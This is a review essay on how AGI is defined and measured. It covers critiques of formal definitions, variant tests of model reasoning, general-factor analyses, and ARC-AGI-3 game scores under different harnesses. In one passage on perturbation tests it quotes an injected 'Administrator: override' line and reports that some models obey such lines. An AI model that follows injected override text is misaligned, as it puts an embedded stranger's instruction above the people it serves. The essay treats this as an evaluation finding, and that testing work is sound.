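Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition of AGI that covers every computable task isn't feasible, because no single method works best for every problem. They also argue that an agent that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each, so an agent that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it.

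The usual reply is that the theorem weights all problems equally, though they aren't equally likely in the real world. Chollet points out that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter had answered the same objection in 2007 by pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight. If the shortest description of 0000 is two bits shorter than that of 0001, their weighting makes 0000 four times as likely. An agent that has seen 000 and predicts another 0 will then be right 80% of the time. They conceded that some other theorem might limit how well a computable agent could do on their measure, but knew of none.

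Unequal weights also weaken the argument about energy. An agent could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and every task would still get some. More importantly, the argument assumes that what an agent learns on one task doesn't help with another, but a person who learns to read can use that skill on both cookery books and train timetables.

The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about which problems it will meet. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point, and it applies equally to their own proposal. If every problem counted the same, no agent would learn new tasks faster than any other on average. They avoid this result by considering only useful tasks, but once they choose some tasks over others, the theorem no longer rules out a broadly capable agent.

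Their case for specialisation is stronger when they rely on evidence. Training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. DeepMind made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins with AlphaFold, a system designed and trained specifically for that problem. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that tasks with a common structure can also help each other. How much a single system can do well therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and researchers have to find that out by experiment. Even if a specialist always wins at its own task, a generalist can still exist, just as a decathlete who loses to the best sprinters is still a good all-round athlete.

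### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues think a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that each of the main definitions of AGI fails one of these conditions. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no system with finite resources could be strong in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, and a system can have a place on it without reaching the top. Goldfeder and colleagues say the definitions from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Chollet are inconsistent because they apply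 the word "general" to human abilities. They consider the definition in OpenAI's charter impossible to assess because it would need an ever-growing set of tests.

Their own definition would be hard to assess too. They leave it to others to say how to decide which tasks are useful. They also measure the speed of learning without correcting for what a system already knows, so the well-prepared learner in the table above would score higher than the quick one. Chollet included prior knowledge in his formula to prevent this.

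Despite the paper's title, the goal is also very broad. A system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would satisfy many definitions of AGI once it had done the learning. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, but their definition requires a system that could learn either. They may mean that separate copies or parts of it would then specialise. If so, they disagree with Hassabis more about how engineers should build an intelligent system than about what it must be able to learn.

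### Generality relative to a set of tasks

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar argues that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies four things: the possible tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. He doesn't say that generality is impossible, and he lists nine conditions for AGI. The system must succeed at most tasks, learn new ones quickly, benefit from earlier experience, combine its skills and cope with small changes. It must also pursue goals, use tools, judge its own chances of success and respect constraints.

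His first theorem is that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. To prove it, he compares a mix that contains only a task the system does well with one that contains only a task it does badly. The proof is valid but doesn't show much, since nobody would base a claim of generality on a single task. It leaves open whether a system could be AGI for one broad, realistic mix and not for another.

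Majumdar also claims that an "arbitrarily small" change in the mix can stop a system from being AGI, but his proof requires the change to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose a system may fail at 5% of tasks and currently fails at 2%. Replacing 4% of the mix with tasks it can't do will raise its failure rate to about 5.9%, so it will no longer qualify. But replacing less than 3% of the mix can't raise the rate above 5%, so the system has a safety margin that the theorem doesn't remove.

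His theorem about robustness has a similar problem. He concludes that a system isn't robust if some change to the tasks, such as new wording, makes it do noticeably worse on any of them. That follows only if the definition allows no exceptions. A system that gets worse on 1% of reworded tasks would pass a standard that allows 5%.

Another theorem concerns evidence that a system transfers what it learns. It limits the expected gap between the system's average score on n practice tasks and its average on the full mix of tasks to √(2I/n), where I measures how much the trained system depends on which practice tasks it was given. A small I therefore makes the gap small and the practice scores more trustworthy. Majumdar infers the opposite, that if I is small, good scores on the practice tasks can't establish wide transfer.

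Finally, Majumdar argues that no computer program can examine every possible agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, under which this kind of limit applies to the behaviour of programs, including those that never stop. But his agents have fixed limits on time and memory. If the list of tasks is also finite, a tester with enough computing power could run the agent on all of them, so the proof needs further assumptions about the tasks. Even where the limit holds, people can still learn a lot about a particular agent, because the limit only rules out a method that works for every agent.

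These faults don't affect his main point, that any score for generality depends on how much weight each task gets. Legg and Hutter set these weights by choosing a programming language, and Chollet by setting a scope and valuing the tasks in it. Goldfeder and colleagues leave them to whoever defines usefulness. But if one system does at least as well as another on every task with the same resources, its average will be at least as high whatever the weights. When each system is better at some tasks, as with a language model and a person, the weights can determine which scores higher, so anyone who calls the model generally intelligent needs to say which tasks they have in mind.

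## Does success on one task predict success on closely related tasks?

Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some alter a problem that a model can solve and check whether it still solves the new version, and they have found some striking failures. Others give many models the same tests and check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the rest. This work has found a strong general factor, much like the one psychologists find in people.

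### Changing the names and numbers

The best-known variant test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school questions that need only basic arithmetic, and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, for 5,000 problems in all. The same method solves every version of a problem. The team also wrote versions with extra conditions, and versions with one added detail that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the 25 models got right.

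| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | One irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |

New names and numbers barely changed GPT-4o's score but lowered the two small models' scores by several points. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems than on a typical new set, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data.

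Luck may explain part of this, since a model with a true success rate of 90% could easily score anywhere from 84 to 96 on a set of 100 problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the difference between the original and new problems isn't statistically significant under a test that some other researchers prefer. The extra conditions don't prove much either, because adding something like a discount on bills over $10 makes a problem longer and harder for anybody.

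Adding irrelevant details lowered scores by far more than chance could explain. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. In another, o1-preview calculated last year's price for some school supplies, although the question asked for today's price. Some models did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question.

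Some questions were less clear. In one, the models had to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". They left the donated food out of the calculation, which counted as a mistake, but a careful reader might do the same because of the word "if". Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they wouldn't expect a change of names to confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they didn't test any children.

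### Defining a concept and then using it

A variant can also test the same knowledge in a different form. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, produce their own example, and edit one so that it did or didn't fit.

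After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when producing an example of it and 40% of the time when editing one. When recognising examples, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published failure rate for recognition is 55% because it uses a scale on which guessing counts as 100%. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

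Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and a good question catches all of them. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can pass the exam without understanding the concept. But the team didn't give the tests to people. Anyone who can define a haiku can probably recognise one, but for the psychological concepts the models had to judge Reddit posts, and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. Many students could define the sunk cost fallacy and still disagree with an expert about a particular post.

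In a second experiment, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate session. GPT-4o was inconsistent in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, the figure was 2% or less. But a model can be consistent and still be wrong, as DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the time when producing examples in the first experiment and 52% when editing them.

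The team also had models write new questions, answer them and mark the answers. They say that every disagreement between a model's answer and its marking reveals some misunderstanding, so the disagreements give a lower limit on how much the models misunderstand. In one case Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then rejected the answer when marking it. But a careless slip in marking would also produce a disagreement, so the lower limit only holds if models never slip.

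### Which failures have shrunk

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (August 2026), Golsefid took the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues had used and altered them in seven ways. The table gives the results for three of the four models as percentages, weighted so that larger changes to the text count more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
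|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 |
| New wording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 |

Rewording and irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two stronger models, which date from 2025. Some of this improvement may come from easier distractions, because GPT-4o mini scored 68% with Golsefid's irrelevant sentences, compared with 54% on the 2024 test. The conflicting instructions included lines such as "Administrator: override". Obeying such a line shows that a model prioritises instructions wrongly, but it is weak evidence about the model's arithmetic.

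The models did worst when a problem contained something impossible, such as a basket with fewer than zero eggs. All three calculated an answer anyway and flagged the impossibility only 7 or 8% of the time. The instructions asked for a number, but the same models flagged missing information more than 90% of the time when a problem left out something essential. The fourth and smallest model, Phi-4-mini, flagged 47% of the impossible problems, so the generally stronger models had no advantage here. Golsefid had no human comparison group. People sometimes make this kind of mistake too. In a well-known French experiment, most of the primary school pupils who were told how many sheep and goats were on a ship used those numbers to calculate the captain's age.

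Newer models can still fail when harder problems are changed. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) present templates for olympiad problems and give examples of how changing a problem affects models' results. GPT-5.2 solved one problem every time in its original wording but only 60% of the time after a rewrite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another fell from 60% to 30% when the problem contained a few typing errors. The team chose these examples to show that its templates can mislead good models, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. If each figure comes from ten attempts, as the round numbers suggest, Gemini's fall from six successes to three could easily be chance.

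*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models on scientific work with many steps. When the testers interfered with the data and statistical evidence, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 percentage points, although the models got almost as far through the work as before. The models that scored best on the undisturbed tasks sometimes lost the most accuracy.

Some gaps are closing very fast. In April 2026 *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested three leading models on 200 hard Sudokus, 200 mazes and 200 puzzles of a kind called Snowflake, and none of the models solved any of them. In October GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of the first 50 Sudokus, 26% of the mazes and every Snowflake puzzle. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the Sudokus and matched Astra on the other two. So success on one kind of puzzle still didn't guarantee success on another, though a maze and a Sudoku are much less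 alike than two wordings of the same question. On 14 of the 50 Sudokus, Claude failed because it ran out of output space rather than because it gave a wrong answer.

### Riddles without the trick

The most useful of the recent variant tests, *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), also gave its questions to people. It took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay. Nine models answered each question ten times, and 100 adults at Princeton University answered six questions each.

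| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models did better than the adults on the original riddles and much worse on the altered ones. All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on the altered versions than on the originals. About 90% of their mistakes on the altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't one.

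Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91% across both kinds of question, far ahead of the others. Even if it solved every genuine riddle, it must have got about 82% of the altered ones right, slightly better than the adults, so the problem isn't built into all language models.

The conditions also favoured the people. The adults had unlimited time, but every model answered with its extended reasoning switched off, so the study doesn't show how the same models perform with it on. Each adult also saw three genuine and three altered riddles in random order and could notice that some had no trick, while the models saw each question on its own. Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be rational to expect a trick in something that looks like a riddle, since riddles online nearly always have one, but they reply that the model still hasn't checked whether this question does.

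The study is a fairer test of Sutskever's claim about generalisation than most, but the adults scored 34 points lower than the models on the genuine riddles. Removing the trick made the questions easier for the adults, so it's hard to say how much of their 80.5% is due to flexible thinking.

### Why a model fails a variant

The riddles are good evidence that memorised examples can cause these failures. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue. Models that could recite more riddles also solved more of them, but the better a model remembered a particular riddle, the less likely it was to solve the altered version. If the models had simply been bad at plain questions, remembering the original wouldn't have mattered. They seem to have recalled the old answer before working through the new question.

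Memorisation explains less of GPT-4o's results on the word problems. If GPT-4o had relied on remembered answers, its score should have fallen when the numbers changed, but it didn't. It may have learned a method that works for any numbers but also learned to use every number in the question, since school problems rarely include irrelevant ones.

Flawed questions and marking also affect scores. When Fascendini and colleagues accepted any logically valid answer instead of only the standard one, the adults' score on genuine riddles rose from 36.7% to 50.5%. The models still did worse on the altered riddles under both ways of marking. Golsefid used language models to write the variants and check that they kept their meaning. The checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidates, but nobody compared a sample with human judgements. The strongest models scored so well on the reworded problems that few of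 those can have been faulty, but the impossible problems would be worth checking.

Random slips are easier to rule out, because a tester can repeat the question. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) did this with 200 questions and four models. In 61 cases, a model took the same steps every time on a hard question, and in 52 of those it was wrong every time. Most of these cases were bound to be wrong, because "hard" meant that the models were right less than 40% of the time, so the 52 failures are weaker evidence of a steady misunderstanding than they seem. Where the steps varied from run to run, the model got the right answer at least once in 27 of 69 cases, so it could sometimes answer a question that it got wrong on another run.

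Some scoring rules make random slips look like evidence that a model's success is spurious. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), which uses data from the olympiad challenge, covers only problems that a model always solves in their original form. It labels the success robust if accuracy drops by no more than 10 points on all seven kinds of rewrite, and spurious if it drops by 25 points or more on at least one. Suppose a model slips at random one time in ten and gets ten attempts at each kind. If it got the original right every time, its success would still have about a 40% chance of being labelled spurious, because the label depends on the worst of seven results.

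To show that a model lacks some piece of understanding, researchers need to know what that understanding consists of, so *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) used an artificial task with two layers, the second of which depends on sums calculated in the first. A network trained on the second layer was almost perfect on ordinary cases, but on cases the researchers had built to be difficult, some of its probabilities were wrong by about 25 percentage points. The network had learned the first layer unevenly and tended to misread sums close to the boundary between two categories, which explained some but not all of its failures. The network is very small compared with a language model, but it shows that a system can get excellent average results after only partly learning a rule, as critics suspect.

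The failures that remain in good models occur on problems that look familiar but can't be solved the usual way, such as a riddle without its trick or a sum with an impossible premise. The usual method still produces a plausible answer. Changes that don't affect which method is right, such as new names or different wording, now reduce accuracy much less on simple problems. This supports a narrower version of the critics' argument, that models apply a method to new cases quite well but are worse at detecting when it no longer applies.

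### A general factor in AI scores

Results from many models seem at first to suggest the opposite. A general factor is a single score for each model that best predicts its results across all the tests. In this invented example, it predicts all of them fully.

| Model | Vocabulary | Coding | Sums | Reworded sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
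| D | 80 | 80 | 70 | 50 |

Anyone who knows a model's vocabulary score can work out its other three scores exactly, so one factor explains 100% of the variance, which measures how much the models differ from one another. If the four tests had nothing to do with each other, the factor would explain only about 25%. When every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and there are K tests, the share is

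(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

For example, five tests with a correlation of 0.71 between each pair would give 77%.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and that one factor explained 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60% in people. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new.

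Later studies found the same pattern with other tests. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, though the paper warns that many of these benchmarks measure much the same thing. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative work and found a factor that explained 81.5% of the variance. This factor remained after the researchers removed the part of the scores that a test of reasoning by analogy could predict.

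Success on one task doesn't always predict success on another. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) show in *On the Measure of a Model* that the models with the best scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles aren't always the ones people prefer in side-by-side comparisons.

### Rise and fall

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, examines whether the general factor has changed as models have improved. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 tests, from February 2019 to December 2025. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the tests he relied on most, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor explained 90% of the variance in scores.

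That figure is high partly because new models are better than old ones at almost everything. When old and new models are analysed together, even barely related abilities would seem closely linked, as they would if five-year-olds and adults took the same tests. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. He also looked at models from the same period, using four tests.

| Period | Models | Share explained by one factor |
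|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the peak to laboratories all relying on larger models and more data, which improved their models at everything together. In his account, they then began to specialise, with models that reason at length, use tools or have extra training in programming. He acknowledges that there are too few models to confirm the last drop statistically. Another possible cause of the drop is that the tests had become too easy. When nearly every model scores above 90%, the small remaining differences are mostly noise, so the correlations fall even without specialisation.

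He also removed the general factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But with five tests that count about equally, the remaining correlations have to average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, just as a pupil's marks can't all be above her own average. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two different groups of skills beneath the general factor.

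### Comparing models and testing one model

The general factor is compatible with the failures on task variants. In the invented table above, every model loses 20 points when the sums are reworded, but the general factor is still perfect. This is because correlations depend on how models score relative to each other, which doesn't change when they all lose the same number of points.

The results of Mirzadeh and colleagues show the same pattern. Across their 25 models, scores on the original problems correlate at about 0.72 with scores on the versions containing an irrelevant detail, almost the same as the average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests. Yet the models' average score fell from 66% to 24%. The original scores were therefore a useful guide to which models would cope best with an irrelevant detail, but a model that solved 87% of the originals could not be expected to solve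 anywhere near 87% of the variants.

Conversely, ability can carry over perfectly to closely related questions within each model even when a comparison of models finds no general factor. This could happen with many specialist models, each limited to one subject such as chemistry or law, if each answered equally well however a question was worded. So when Krakauer writes that AI models show general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", he is describing how a group of models differ, not claiming that any one of them can apply its abilities in a new setting.

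This matters to anyone deciding when to trust a model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model with a very good average can still be hard to use if it fails on tasks similar to ones it does well and the user can't tell which. A ranking helps a company choose which model to buy, but staff can't use it to predict which of their questions the model will get wrong.

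### What a test within one model would look like

To find out whether a single model's ability carries over, a tester could take problems the model has just solved and measure how often it solves the same problem again, a variant of it, and an unrelated problem of the same difficulty. Here are invented results for two models.

| Model | Same problem again | Variant | Unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|
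| E | 95% | 93% | 70% |
| F | 95% | 76% | 70% |

Repeating the original problem shows how often the model slips, and the unrelated problem shows how well it does without any help from the original. The gap between these two success rates, 25 points for each model, is the most we could expect success on the original to add on a variant. Model E scores 23 points higher on the variant than on the unrelated problem, and model F only 6, although their average scores on the original problems would look equally good. The tester should choose the variants before seeing any answers, keep them out of training data, and have people do the same problems.

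*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) contains visual puzzles based on 16 concepts, with many different puzzles for each, so solving one puzzle isn't enough to do well on a concept. People averaged over 90% on 11 of the concepts and over 80% on the rest, while GPT-4 scored below 30% on all but one. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested newer models on the same puzzles and also collected the rule behind each answer in words, which can reveal correct answers based on the wrong rule.

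Another approach is to test one model on increasingly difficult problems, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed. Dhar and colleagues recommend this for language models, but their formula for generality scores an agent that solves everything up to difficulty level 5 lower than one that solves everything up to level 2, which can't be what they intended. A curve of the model's success against difficulty is more useful than their score.

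*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on several types of puzzle, with five puzzles of each type at each of four difficulty levels. On nine of the ten types with listed results, GPT-5 solved nearly everything up to some level and then less and less, as a general solver should. The exception was Solo, a form of Sudoku, where it solved all five trivial puzzles, none of the easy ones, all five normal ones and four of the five hard ones. Its answers to the easy puzzles were shorter than those at any other level, even trivial, so it may have stopped working too soon. Running it again on a few dozen easy puzzles, with an instruction to check each grid, would show whether it can solve them.

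## Can current systems work out unfamiliar environments?

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games without instructions. It tests how well models cope when they have to work out the rules for themselves, whereas a reworded sum tests whether they can apply a method they know to a slightly different case. The best AI models scored below 1% at launch. By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%, but only when the testing software let the models keep what they had worked out on earlier moves.

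### From puzzles to games

The foundation's earlier tests used static puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published in 2019 with his theory of intelligence, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules take several steps to work out. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games.

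ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for AI for about five years, and ARC-AGI-2 for less than two. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%.

The foundation believes that training on similar puzzles explains part of this progress. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning, millions of times. In one of the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's data files use those codes, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the codes. The model had clearly seen ARC data in training, though this doesn't show how much the data helped.

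Models that did well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles did much worse on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 both scored above 90% on the puzzles, but GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### Learning the rules of a game

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and nothing changes until the player acts. At launch, models received a prompt saying that they were playing a game and should try to win, but not what counted as winning. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and can collide. The first level is easy, and later levels require the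 player to combine what they have learned.

In the game cd82, for example, the player sees a container and, in the top left corner, a target pattern. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The side that gets painted depends on which way the container is facing. The player has to work out what each key does, guess that the pattern in the corner is the goal, and then turn the container the right way before each dip.

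In the spring, models could do only part of this. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 recorded attempts, describes how Opus 4.7 played cd82. By its fourth move it had identified which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had detected the paint. It never connected either with the target, and it scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for familiar ones, including one about flooding a board with colour.

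Opus 4.7 also completed the first level of another game, ka59, in 37 moves without understanding it. It treated clicking as a way to teleport its character, and the level could be completed despite this mistake. The next level required it to push things and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and got no further. As with the variants of word problems, the first success was weak evidence of understanding, which became clear only when the situation changed.

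### How ARC Prize scores the players

About 500 members of the public tried the games before launch, with ten people on each game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the foundation didn't choose these people for their skill at puzzles. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

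The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score for that level is

(baseline actions / system's actions)²

A system that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, however long the system thinks between them. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. A system gets a small bonus for beating the baseline, but can't score more than 100% on a game. The table shows how this works for four invented systems.

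| Result in a game with five levels | Score |
|---|---|
| Completes every level in the baseline number of actions | 100% |
| Completes three levels at the baseline, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Completes every level in twice the baseline number | 25% |
| Completes only the first level, at the baseline | 7% |

A system that finishes the whole game slowly can score less than one that gets stuck after three levels, so a low score doesn't show whether a system failed to work out the rules or just took a long time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 games that the foundation has published.

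### The scores in 2026

The foundation tests commercial models on another 55 games that it doesn't publish. It made these harder than the public games and deliberately different from them. The table gives percentage scores for the foundation's two harnesses. A dash means there is only a Standard result.

| Month | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
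| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The last three Standard scores come from the foundation's 4 December results, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Standard harness changed slightly during the year. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* mentions a new prompt that explicitly invites models to write notes for later moves. This may have helped later models a little, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from below 1% to 81%.

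The high scores come from a few models. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October.

### What a model remembers between moves

A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so at every move the harness has to send it the information it needs about the game so far. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which is the working it produces before each reply and which the company doesn't show to users. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

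OpenAI had argued for these features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI ran the public games again with retained reasoning and compaction, the settings it uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

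OpenAI obviously wanted a better score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra in September support OpenAI's diagnosis. The foundation tested the model at six settings for how much it reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
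| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

The bottom row also suggests that the adapter does more than preserve hidden reasoning. If a model set to "none" does no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve, yet Astra still scored 61 points higher with it. Keeping a better record of earlier moves probably accounts for much of that gain. Oddly, with the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. When it couldn't reason in private, it may have reasoned more in its replies, which it could still read on the next move.

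Something besides poor memory may also have held models back in the spring. *DiG-bench* (2026) tests how well players discover the rules of text-based games. Outside the benchmark, its developers also rewrote five public ARC games as short strings, and in these versions people no longer needed fewer steps than AI. Some of people's advantage in the original games may therefore come from seeing shapes on a grid, although the rewritten games weren't exact copies.

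### The model, or the model with its software?

The Decoder reports that the foundation initially defended its single harness, telling OpenAI that a standard set-up without special settings for each company makes comparisons fair. Since September it has published both scores because it thinks they answer different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare when each has to decide for itself what to write down, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

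Which model is ahead depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness, but Astra leads by about 2 points with the adapter.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers could remember why they made their earlier moves. They had no scratch pad or code interpreter, and relying on written notes alone would have been a strange way for them to play. But the games are also supposed to test memory, according to the foundation's earlier technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If software manages a model's memory, the model arguably hasn't passed that part of the test by itself.

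A harness can also contain knowledge about the games, which is a more serious problem. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. This problem was the foundation's main reason for distrusting harnesses. It applies much less to the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses the same memory features for ordinary conversations and programming, and they contain no hints about the games.

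Other harnesses add tools. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, a model writes the rules of a game as a computer program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema and 13.3% with the official harness, using the same weights. The team reran the model's weaker games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score, which helped, but hardly enough to explain the 82-point difference.

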